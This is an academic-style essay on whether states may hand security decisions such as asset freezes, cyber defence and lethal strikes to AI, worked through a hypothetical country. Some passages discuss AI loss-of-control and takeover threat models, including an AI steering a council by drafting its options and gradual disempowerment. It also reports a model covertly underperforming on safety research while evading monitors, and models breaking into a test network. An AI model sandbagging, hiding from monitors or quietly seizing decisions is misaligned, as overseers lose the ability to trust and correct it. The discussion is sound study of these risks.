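Volokh also doubts that officials ever act in the name of millions of people who disagree with one another. A friend who studies your tastes and buys you a present has bought it for you, but you didn't choose it. Elena could say the same about any decision her government makes after it loses her vote. If he is right, the public never had authorship of such decisions, so the national system can't take it away.

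### Which premises apply to machines?

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that decisions made by AI algorithms can't count as made in the public's name, and that extensive use of such algorithms undermines the public's authorship. But the case against contractors rests partly on premises about private interests, which need not be involved when the state owns the machine.

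| Premise about contractors | Does it apply to an AI that the state owns and runs? |
|---|---|
| They work for profit | No, though it applies to a company that supplies the AI |
| They act on their own view of what is justified | Only if the AI has such a view |
| They subject people to another private person's will | Probably not |
| Politicians can't step in to guide them | Only if nobody can give the AI new instructions |
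| They don't work out the public interest together with other officials | Yes, at least at present |

Harel's premise about acting on one's own view makes the argument strongest against sophisticated machines, which are also the most likely to decide well. A program that matches names against a list has no opinion about whether a freeze is just, so its results seem to belong to the ministry. An AI that weighed each case and could refuse on moral grounds would be more like a mercenary, because it would act on its own view.

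Politicians may even find the AI system easier to direct than human analysts. If a minister issued new guidance on freezes, 400 analysts with old habits might take a year to follow it, while the ministry could update its software overnight. The referendum would remove this advantage by permanently closing the system to new instructions. But then the problem is that the arrangement is permanent, and a permanent corps of human analysts whom no minister could instruct would have the same problem.

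That leaves the shared work of interpretation. Nadia and her colleagues could argue about a borderline case like the bakery's, and a minister who disagreed could join in. Software that applies the results of such arguments doesn't obviously cut the public off from that work, as long as officials keep arguing. It would if the system settled the hard cases by itself and officials stopped discussing them.

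The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli also thinks that the reasons behind a public decision matter. In *The Privatized State* (2024), a reply to critics of her book of the same name, she describes lawmakers instructed to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise them favours for passing such a law. The lawmakers pass it for the sake of the favours, it creates the jobs, and the donors then break their promise. The citizens got what they asked for and nobody received a bribe, but Cordelli thinks the lawmakers still carried out the donors' will. Similarly, if a commercial supplier trained the national system to make its product look effective, the system might freeze the right accounts for the wrong reasons, and the freezes would serve the supplier's purposes.

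Her deeper objection doesn't depend on private interests. She notes that rule by a robot seems compatible with republican freedom, since a robot that isn't an agent can't dominate anyone. She takes this as a sign that republicans are missing something. On her own view, which draws on Kant, citizens must be able to actively help shape the laws and to resist becoming mere means to other people's ends, so a people can't validly authorise an autocratic master. She also argues that better results can't simply make up for rule by an "alien will", since most of us would refuse an enlightened dictator who decided better than a democratic government.

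This objection does apply to the referendum, because it concerns what happens to the citizens rather than the machine's goals. But it may also count against decisions made by human officials. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by human bureaucrats faces similar challenges. Elena played no part in Nadia's decisions either. If citizens can influence the rules for freezing accounts, they may be less passive under the software than they were under the analysts.

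### Rule by those who know best

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good for the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of government *guardianship* and considered it the main rival to democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he applied the idea to security, where ordinary voters seemed unable to judge the issues and had in effect left them to experts. Dahl accepted delegating decisions to experts as long as voters kept the final say, as patients do with their doctors, but he objected to giving it up.

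Guardians would have to know which policies work, which aims are worth pursuing and how much to sacrifice for them, and they would have to put the public good before their own. Rost reports that Dahl thought these demands practically impossible to satisfy and saw no identifiable group that had shown the required competence.

An AI with a superb record might satisfy the first demand, but technical skill doesn't settle what to aim for. Suppose the national system can run under either of two policies. A cautious policy freezes 1,000 accounts a year, 20 of them belonging to innocent people, and stops seven attacks. An aggressive one freezes 5,000, 100 of them belonging to innocent people, and stops ten. Even perfect forecasts of these figures wouldn't settle whether stopping three more attacks justifies freezing the accounts of 80 more innocent people. That depends partly on how bad the attacks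 would be and partly on how much risk people are willing to accept in order to be left alone.

An AI may one day judge such trade-offs more wisely than any voter. That would make Dahl's doubts about human guardians out of date, but it wouldn't follow that the AI should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know far better than you whether you need an operation, but still needs your consent to operate.

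Patients do agree to operations, and 4.2 million citizens have agreed to the national system. Estlund's point shows that competence alone doesn't confer authority, but people may still be able to confer authority on something competent by agreeing to it.

### What can voters give away?

Elena can't complain merely because she lost. Her country needs one policy on attacks, and if every voter had a veto, a single person could force the other 6,999,999 to accept worse protection. Majorities may normally bind her because she has an equal say both in this vote and in the next one, which she may win, but this referendum takes away the next vote.

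Her six-year-old daughter, Ida, had no say. In 30 years, roughly half the voters will be people who were children or not yet born at the time of the referendum. Thomas Jefferson raised this difficulty in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that time.

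Jefferson's proposal is hard to accept, since every generation inherits borders, debts and dams that it didn't choose. Some constitutions even contain rules that no later majority may change. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But such a rule removes one option to keep the others open, so Ida's generation could still govern itself. The referendum takes away that generation's ability to govern its own security. It also protects Ida from attacks, and she might grow up to be glad of it, but she could have had the same protection from a system that her generation was free to switch off.

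John Stuart Mill discusses an individual version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He usually opposed interfering with people's voluntary choices, but he thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill's reason was that we leave people alone because we value their liberty, and this person would be using his liberty to give up all of it from then on.

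Sailors who agree to obey a captain for one voyage also waive some of their claims, but they get them back when the ship docks. Mill's argument applies only to the slave, because the slave's waiver is irrevocable. By the same reasoning, voters could give an AI control of their security for five years and then decide whether to renew, but they couldn't give up that control permanently.

Some irrevocable choices are acceptable, such as having children, donating a kidney or flooding a valley to build a reservoir. These use up particular options, while the slave gives up the power to make all later choices. If Elena's country permanently automated its weather forecasts, hardly anyone would object on Mill's grounds. Giving up control of security is closer to slavery because whoever can freeze accounts and arrest people can also stop citizens from organising to change anything else. In one respect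 the referendum is worse than the slave's contract, since the slave gives up only his own freedom, while the 4.2 million people who voted yes also gave up the share of control that belonged to the other 5.8 million.

Cordelli is stricter than Mill. She imagines a people who vote for a constitution that allows temporary dictatorship and who keep the power to revise it. Mill's argument seems to permit this, but she thinks the dictatorship would still turn citizens into passive subjects while it lasted. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could similarly appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that this arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had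 not done so.

Even a five-year mandate could become permanent in practice if voters kept renewing it until no skilled analysts were left. By then, courts, banks and airports might also have built their procedures around the system. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that lost expertise and the cost of removing AI from many institutions could make a loss of control irreversible. If AI systems were fully in charge, they would also have to agree to hand power back. Voters could therefore lose the ability to revoke their waiver without ever having voted to make it permanent.

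### A loss that nobody chose

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a much larger version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Discussions of AI risk often imagine machines that suddenly seize power. They argue that humans could lose power without any seizure, even if every AI did what its owner wanted:

1. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
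2. AI will increasingly do that work better or more cheaply, so institutions will need people less.
3. People will then have less influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
5. Institutions that insist on keeping humans involved will lose out to those that don't.
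6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable even to secure their own survival.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* is about machines seizing power, but it distinguishes two kinds of loss that could also happen gradually. People are *incapacitated* if they can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build a good life. Humanity is *disenfranchised* if it no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Ida's grandchildren could be disenfranchised even if they were safe and rich.

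Small steps can add up to a loss of control. In a hypothetical national security council of nine members, decisions need five votes. Ministers replace human members with AI systems one at a time, whenever a system has the better record. After four replacements, the five remaining humans can still outvote the AI members if they all agree. The fifth replacement is no bigger than the first, and the evidence for it may be better, but it gives the AI members enough votes to settle any question together and leaves the four remaining humans unable to decide anything without AI votes.

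Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to model changes of this kind. They track how many humans and AIs belong to the groups that can decide an outcome. But an AI can also take control of the council without being a member, by drafting the options, because the members may never learn about the ones it leaves out. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the routes he describes.

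None of this shows that the process is under way or that it would run to the end. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and nobody has observed a whole society go through the process. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to their paper by assuming that humans will own and control the AI systems. If that assumption holds, some humans would stay in charge, though perhaps very few. Thezvi replies that many owners will let their systems act on their own, because owners who insist on approving everything will be too slow to compete.

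Delegation can also increase control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control of details while keeping control of what they care about most. Elena's country had little control over terrorism when its analysts missed half the plots. If the national system finds them all, and parliament still decides how many innocent people's accounts it is willing to freeze to achieve this, the country has gained more control than it has lost. The loss is more serious if the country can no longer change the goal.

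Suppose that over 20 years, 40 agencies each hand one task to an AI, for good reasons and with their minister's approval, and that by the end no human can change the country's security policy. It is hard to say who wronged the citizens. Each agency can say that its decision saved lives and that the other 39 decisions would have led to the same loss of control without it. If no one broke a duty, the citizens have suffered a misfortune but not a wrong.

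A comparison with water rights suggests a better answer. Thirty farms along a river each have a permit to take 3 per cent of its water, so together they take 90 per cent and the village downstream runs dry. No farmer takes more than the permit allows, but the authority that issued the permits was responsible for adding them up. Cordelli makes a similar criticism of governments that assess each privatisation on its own merits. A state's dependence on contractors grows with how much it has outsourced in total, so assessing contracts one at a time will never reveal it.

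The government of Elena's country is in the same position as the water authority, because it approved all 40 decisions and could have kept count. Its failure to do so might be excusable if nobody could have foreseen the result, but that excuse became weaker once researchers had published warnings of the danger. The hardest case is one where the government did keep count but went ahead because a hostile neighbour was automating faster, since it may then have had no better option. The citizens' complaint would be that the two governments failed to agree on a limit, and it is much less clear that either government alone had a duty to secure an agreement.

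### Who can tell whether it works?

Defenders of the referendum can credit it with good results only if somebody can verify those results. The national system's log for last year lists 40 attacks that it stopped. No attack succeeded, but that would also be true if nobody had planned any. An auditor could ask for the evidence, but would only be reading more of the system's output if the system selects and summarises that evidence.

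A society in this position can't know that its security policy is working, even if the policy is excellent. So no one can honestly give the usual justification for delegating, which is that the machine does better than people did. If the government owes Elena a justification for the power it has set over her, it can't give her one by repeating the system's log.

People rely on many things they can't understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost replies that someone still has to assess the record, and that this leads to a regress. People would need good measures of success to judge a superintelligence's performance, but it might be the only one able to tell whether the measures were good. For instance, if the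 ministry counts prevented attacks, it needs to know whether the count includes people who would never have attacked.

It is easier to evaluate a system when outsiders can check its predictions, as they could with COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate how likely offenders are to commit another crime. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, but required warnings about its limits and left the decision to the judge. The company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret, yet researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each case. The researchers didn't need to understand the software, because they could compare predictions with what the offenders went on to do. That comparison is impossible when a system prevents the event it predicted, or when it alone records whether the event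 took place.

Cordelli sees a similar problem with human contractors. The more a government outsources, the less it can find out about costs and performance, and the worse it becomes at choosing contractors and holding them to their contracts. AI could make this worse if rival suppliers all trained their systems on the same records, because a second opinion bought by the ministry wouldn't be independent.

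### When AI vouches for AI

AI developers face this problem when they decide whether a new system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could justify the claim that an AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. At first the developer might show that the AI isn't capable of causing one, or that security measures would stop it. With more capable systems, the developer would have to show that the AI can be trusted to behave well. Eventually the systems may become too complex for humans to assess, and the developer would then use a *deference* argument, claiming that the system is safe because credible AI advisers judge it so.

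An adviser is credible if it is at least as competent as the human experts and reliably gives its best judgement. Clymer and colleagues expect competence to be easy to establish by watching how the adviser performs, but honesty is harder to establish. Developers might try to read an adviser's beliefs from its internal workings and compare them with its statements, but as of 2024 no one had definitively located such beliefs. They might instead consult several advisers, on the theory that these are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they are pretending to be well behaved while waiting for a chance to misbehave, but the developers would then have to rule out that pretence.

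How much the extra advisers add depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose that each of three advisers wrongly approves a dangerous system 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only once in 8,000 cases. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spot, all three will approve it once in 20 cases, and the second and third advisers add no protection.

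Clymer and colleagues also identify a more basic difficulty, which is that developers can test an adviser on questions they can answer themselves but need it most for those they can't, such as whether thousands of pages of research show that a system is safe. An adviser that passes these tests may still be dishonest when people can't check its answers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

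One proposed solution is for people to check a weak AI, use it to help them check a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that no adviser has to judge something far beyond what its own checkers could judge. But errors can accumulate. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of producing an adviser as trustworthy as the one before, the chance that ten steps all succeed is about 90 per cent. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about 60 per cent.

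If the adviser finds a flaw in the new system, it can show people the flaw, and they can often confirm it even if they would never have found it themselves. If it finds none, they can only trust its report. Developers can therefore use AI to search for dangers without giving up their own judgement, but they do give it up when they treat the adviser's failure to find a flaw as proof that the system is safe.

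Even a perfectly honest AI adviser would leave open who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and they count thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. An AI may be better than anyone at estimating whether a new system stays below that figure. But the people who might die have a claim to a say in whether the figure is low enough, and the AI's skill at estimating the risk doesn't entitle it, or the company that consults it, to accept the risk for them.

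## What if an AI would protect people better?

Elena's daughter Ida has a claim to a say in how her country defends itself, and also a claim to stay alive. Suppose the ministry switched off an AI system because it denied suspects a human decision, and that system would have found the bomb at Ida's school. Her parents could fairly ask why the suspects' claim to a human decision came before Ida's claim to stay alive.

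Ida's claim has a negative part, that others must not kill her, and a positive part, that her government must take some trouble to stop people who try. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) argue that civilian AI systems should respect only negative rights, because they think positive duties naturally fall to the state. If they are right, a ministry that hands protection over to an AI still owes Ida that protection.

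### What states owe

The leading case on the positive duty is the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The court held that a state can breach the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and didn't take the steps reasonably expected of them. But the family lost on this point by seventeen votes to three, because they could not identify a decisive stage at which the police should have known of such a risk.

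AI could change what the police ought to know. If software already on the market would have picked out Paget-Lewis a week earlier, the family could have argued that the police had failed by not using it. *Osman* also limits the duty to protect, since the police have to respect due process and people's rights to liberty and privacy. If suspects have a right to a human decision, it might be another such limit. *Osman* therefore establishes that Ida has a claim, but not that it defeats the suspects' claim.

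### A duty to use the better machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that armies may one day have a duty to use autonomous weapons. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers shoot early out of fear, and some take revenge. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait until it is sure of its target. It also doesn't have to force new information to fit its expectations, a mistake Arkin believes the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made.

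If robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, more civilians would survive, and Arkin says there might then be a moral imperative to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch has called it a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities, and finds this hard to square with its call for a ban on lethal robots. (Human Rights Watch could reply that a human still chooses where to send a guided bomb.)

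Arkin's claim is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. His prototype had run only in simulation, and he expected progress to be slow. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser makes a similar argument about drones remotely piloted by humans. He sees them as part of a long trend of moving soldiers farther from their enemies, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). He argues that commanders fighting for a just cause shouldn't expose their soldiers to deadly risks that achieve nothing. So if a drone can do the job equally well, using it is "in fact, obligatory", other things being equal (quoted in the blog post *The Moral Case for Drones*, 2012).

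This principle doesn't support taking the decision away from the pilot who killed Tomas, because that pilot was already safe in a control room. It would support using an autonomous weapon if, for example, the enemy had jammed the radio link and the only alternative was to send soldiers on foot. Strawser's other reason, that drones kill fewer civilians than other forms of attack, applies more easily to AI, provided that AI weapons also kill fewer civilians.

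### Ten deaths or six

Suppose an army has to carry out 100 attacks, each on one enemy soldier, near a village of 10,000 people. If human pilots decide when to fire, the attacks kill ten villagers. If an AI decides, they kill six. All 100 soldiers die either way, but if the AI decides, they die without a human decision. Assume, despite the earlier doubts, that each soldier has a claim to a human decision.

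If a soldier's right to be killed only by a human is absolute, the army must use the pilots even if they would kill 1,000 villagers and the AI would kill none. But the villagers' right not to be killed can't also be absolute, or the army would have to stop fighting. An absolutist who isn't a pacifist therefore seems to believe that a soldier's right to a human killer is stricter than a villager's right to life. The absolutist can reply that absolute rights forbid only what attackers do to people deliberately, and that the pilots kill villagers as a side effect. This reply is consistent, but it gives weaker protection to the people who are not fighting.

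Perhaps the claim instead gives way once the stakes pass a *threshold*. The AI saves four lives by replacing 100 human decisions, or one life for every 25 decisions. If the threshold is one life for every ten decisions, the army must use the pilots, and if it is one for every 50, it may use the AI. It is hard to see what could justify either figure. The army could also get the answer it wanted by choosing how many campaigns to count together. If the claim gives way only when 100 lives are at stake, a campaign that saves four falls far short, but a policy covering 25 such campaigns reaches the threshold.

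A third approach, which Scanlon's theory supports, is to compare people's complaints one against one, without adding them up. If the army uses the pilots, some villagers lose their lives. If it uses the AI, no human decides to kill each soldier, but he would have died anyway. The villager's complaint is far stronger, and 100 weaker complaints don't combine to outweigh it, so the army should use the AI even if it saves only one villager.

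That reasoning is simplest if the six villagers whom the AI kills are among the ten whom the pilots would have killed. But they might be six different people, in which case ten people live who would have died, and six die who would have lived. All 16 have their lives at stake, so comparing them one against one produces a tie. Some philosophers would break the tie by counting the people on each side, which favours the AI.

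The last view is that *killing counts for more than failing to save*. It doesn't help the objector here, because the army kills the villagers whoever decides. But suppose that the pilots and the AI would each kill six villagers, and that the pilots would also let a rocket crew escape and kill four more. Ten villagers would still die with the pilots and six with the AI, but the army would only be failing to save those four. Someone who thinks the army must avoid wronging people itself before it prevents harm by others would then have a reason to prefer the pilots.

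An objector willing to add claims together can calculate how bad losing a human decision must be for the two sides to balance. In the original case, it must be one twenty-fifth as bad as losing one's life. In the case of the rocket crew, it need only be one fiftieth as bad, if failing to save someone is half as bad as killing them.

But the distinction between killing and failing to save seems strongest when the only way to save people is to kill someone else, as in Transplant. It is much weaker when saving them requires a lesser wrong. Most people would break a promise to save a stranger's life, for example. The AI doesn't cause the soldiers' deaths, since they die either way, so the objector still has to show that taking away a human decision is more like killing than like breaking a promise.

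### Whose risk goes down?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons without adding up lives. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. The first two policies in the table are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add the third.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
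|---|---|---|
| Halve everybody's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Help most people at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everybody, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but a million people can object that it makes their own risk five times as high for the sake of others. The third is unequal, but nobody has that complaint. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would resemble the third policy. The attacking army's soldiers would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less than before. They compare this with building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the people below are safer overall.

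They require the weapons to put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. They would therefore reject a robot that protected its own side's soldiers by endangering more foreign civilians, even though Strawser's concern for soldiers might seem to favour it.

Simpson and Müller say that a weapon that meets both conditions and still kills a civilian *infringes* her right without *violating* it. They take these terms from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, for whom violating a right means infringing it when one ought not to. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the civilian's death, just as nobody is to blame if a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. Somebody may still owe her family compensation.

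This approach breaks the tie in the village. Before the attacks, each villager's risk is 10 in 10,000 with the pilots and 6 in 10,000 with the AI, so each has a reason to prefer the AI, whoever the six victims turn out to be.

The argument would fail if the risk were unevenly spread. Suppose 500 of the villagers are shepherds, the AI sometimes mistakes their sticks for rifles, and five of its six victims are shepherds. If the pilots' mistakes fall evenly on everyone, a shepherd's risk is 1 in 1,000 with the pilots and 1 in 100 with the AI. Fewer villagers die in total, but the shepherds are in the same position as the million people in the second policy. The argument would also fail if autonomous drones were so cheap that the army carried out 200 attacks instead of 100. At the same rate, the AI would kill 12 villagers, more than the pilots would have killed.

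Simpson and Müller also assume that soldiers have no complaint about being killed, which someone arguing on Marek's behalf would dispute. Their argument could justify using the AI to the villagers without justifying it to him.

### What the villagers can say

The villagers' claims are especially hard for an objector to dismiss because they pass every test the objector applies to the soldiers' claims. Each villager has a separate complaint that doesn't need to be added to the others to count, and the interest at stake is obvious. The villagers have not joined an army or threatened anyone.

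The villagers don't get a human decision from the pilots either. A pilot who fires at a soldier and kills a shepherd behind a wall may never have known she was there. At best, the pilots show human recognition to the soldiers, and four villagers die as a result. Anyone who objects that machines treat people as objects should be troubled by this.

An appeal to dignity doesn't avoid the problem. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a basic standard under which an attack respects dignity only if, among other things, it minimises incidental harm to civilians. The theologian and philosopher Bernhard Koch defends an argument much like Heyns's, though he admits it rests on an intuition. But in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, he also allows that precise weapons might be an improvement in terms of dignity, because imprecise ones have left many people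 to die slowly and in agony.

Koch points out that most of us would let a robot remove our appendix if robots did it more successfully than surgeons. He thinks killing is different because it doesn't serve the interests of the person killed. The villager falls between the two cases. The attack isn't for her benefit, but she benefits if it is accurate, and in that respect she has the same reason as the patient to prefer the machine.

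The objector's best reply is that the army has other options. Asaro would let software advise a soldier who still decides. If an AI can tell a shepherd from a rifleman, it can warn the pilot or block the shot. Suppose the pilot and the AI must both agree to an attack, and the AI blocks the attacks that would have killed five of the pilots' ten victims. Then five villagers die, fewer than with the AI alone, and a human still decides to kill each soldier who dies. The army would hit fewer targets, and some of the soldiers it missed might kill people later, but it would no longer have to choose between keeping human decisions and saving villagers. Arkin's proposal to use robots alongside soldiers could allow a similar arrangement. These arrangements all depend on the pilot having time to decide.

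### Attacks too fast for people

Some defences already work faster than people can think. Arkin mentions Phalanx, a gun that protects warships and can find, track and fire at incoming threats by itself. Few people would want a sailor to deliberate over each missile. Defenders of the national system could make the same argument about a computer infection that spreads within a second.

AI has certainly made attackers more capable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network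 on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A duty officer who needs ten minutes per decision could make about 90 decisions during the median run. These results therefore don't show that humans are too slow to respond, although individual steps in an attack may take only moments.

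The number of attempts is a bigger problem than speed. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, and few ministries could find 1,000 officers to watch for them at once. That is a good reason to let AI sort the alarms, and perhaps to let it take defensive steps that staff can easily reverse.

British officials have warned against delegating many more security decisions to AI for now. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a mistaken defence can disable the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. His objection is instrumental, so better AI systems would weaken it.

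Necessity also requires that there be no reasonable alternative, and in computer security there often is one. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). An organisation that fixes its old weaknesses needs fewer split-second decisions, whether by people or AI.

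### Justified, or only excused?

Suppose, though, that an infection really is spreading too fast for humans to respond. The national system closes a clinic's network, and Dr Osei, who runs the clinic, has to cancel 40 appointments. Has the ministry wronged her by acting without a human decision?

If people have a right to a human decision only where one is possible, an emergency removes Dr Osei's claim to one, and the ministry owes her nothing on that account. Alternatively, she may have had a claim that the emergency overrode. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker acted rightly, but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, the ministry might owe Dr Osei an explanation, compensation and an effort to make such closures rarer.

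The ministry might instead plead an *excuse*, which means admitting that an act was wrong but denying that the person who did it deserves blame, as when somebody panics in a fire. This defense fits the ministry badly because officials had years to decide how the system should respond to an infection, even though the infection itself allowed only a second.

Which of the first two answers is right probably depends on the stakes. Dr Osei doesn't seem to have a strong claim to a human decision about a closure that staff can undo in an hour. If the system fired missiles at the building the attack came from, the people inside would surely have some claim to a human decision, even if an emergency could override it. But an emergency justifies only what it requires. The infection may justify the system's closing the network on Monday without asking anybody, but it doesn't justify keeping the network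 closed on Thursday.

### Who started the fire?

People who help create an emergency have a weaker case for appealing to it. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. Several parties may have contributed to the danger from AI attackers. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Governments and businesses also left their systems exposed. The head of the NCSC blames the growing danger on weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

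Suppose Elena's ministry put off repairs for ten years to save money and now announces that only an AI with power over every network can keep the country safe. Elena has good reason to object. But Ida didn't put off the repairs, so her claim to protection is as strong as ever.

A man who carelessly starts a fire in a block of flats may break down a neighbour's door to rescue her children, and in fact he must. The fire doesn't excuse him from paying for the door. The ministry may likewise use the AI if nothing else would protect people in time, but its earlier negligence adds to what it owes them. It should make the repairs while the AI is running, to end the emergency. A company that helped to create the danger and then sold the defence would owe people similarly, and it could hardly cite necessity to justify continuing to make the danger worse.

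### When is it rational to delegate?

People often delegate to agents who don't fully share their goals, such as financial advisers who charge high fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when it is rational to do this with an AI. They consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the problems and options open to it.

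Delegating *every* decision is rational only under extreme conditions. If the values match, the person must *totally trust* the AI, which means that for any quantity X and any number t,

the person's estimate of X, on learning that the AI expects X to be at least t, is at least t.

For example, if the ministry learned that the AI expected a policy to save at least 20 lives, the ministry would have to expect at least 20 too, and the same would have to hold for every other question. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Given some technical assumptions, a person who learned everything about the AI's beliefs and values would have to agree with its preferences between actions. This counts against the referendum in Elena's country, which handed the national system all decisions about freezes, arrests and strikes.

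Delegating a *particular* kind of decision is easier to justify. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gains 2 on average by opening it, so on her own she always does. Bob knows one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, she would gain 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and Alice doesn't know which. He may therefore open a box she would want left shut, or leave shut one she would want opened. Her average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If he valued opening it only half a unit more or less than she does, he would make the same choices as if he shared her values, and she should delegate.

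Reach, or the range of options someone has access to, can matter even if Alice and Bob are equally accurate and want the same things. In another example, Alice has access to three kinds of box and Bob has access to five, including the two best. Alice would gain about 0.67 on average by choosing for herself and 1.9 by sending Bob. Greater reach can also make things worse if it exposes her to problems with much worse outcomes.

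The account can help a ministry judge whether a system will serve its purposes, but all the payoffs belong to the person who delegates. The bakery owner and Marek appear only as part of what is in the box. The ministry could count wrongs against them as losses to itself, but those wrongs would then matter only as much as the ministry happened to care about them, and a large enough benefit would outweigh any of them. If the objections are sound, the ministry must first ask whether it is entitled to let Bob open the box, and a good average result doesn't show that it is.

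The calculation also counts reach only for its effect on the ministry's results. A system that can inspect and freeze every account in the country has far more reach than 400 analysts did, and if it stops more attacks, its score improves. Elena may be safer as a result, but that reach also gives the system more power over her.

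## What safeguards would answer the objections?

Elena's parliament wants to keep the national system because it stops attacks, but it also wants to answer the people who say the system wrongs them. The security minister proposes a single rule requiring a human to approve every freeze, arrest or strike beforehand.

The rule would achieve less than it seems to. The official who approves a freeze on the bakery owner's account doesn't know about the invoices that explain her payments, because nobody has asked for them. Elena would still live under a power she can't check, since the official works for the minister. The rule might have helped Marek, but only if the person approving the strike could see him and had time to refuse. Different complaints call for different safeguards:

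| Who complains | What would answer the complaint | Someone it wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A person targeted by a weapon | A human who sees the target and can still choose not to fire | A shepherd behind a wall, whom the pilot never sees |
| A suspect | Reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal | Marek, who died before he could appeal |
| An official who must answer for the system | Time, training and regular practice | Elena, if skilled officials obey a vindictive minister |
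| A citizen living under the system | The power to contest its decisions, and to replace it or switch it off | Marek, who has no vote in his enemy's country |
| The political community | Time limits, and enough trained staff to manage without the system | The bakery owner, whose account stays frozen until the next review |

### Reasons that a suspect can answer

A bakery owner whose account an AI system has frozen can't rebut a letter that mentions only "suspicious activity". If the letter says that the reason was three payments to a particular company in March, she can show what she bought.

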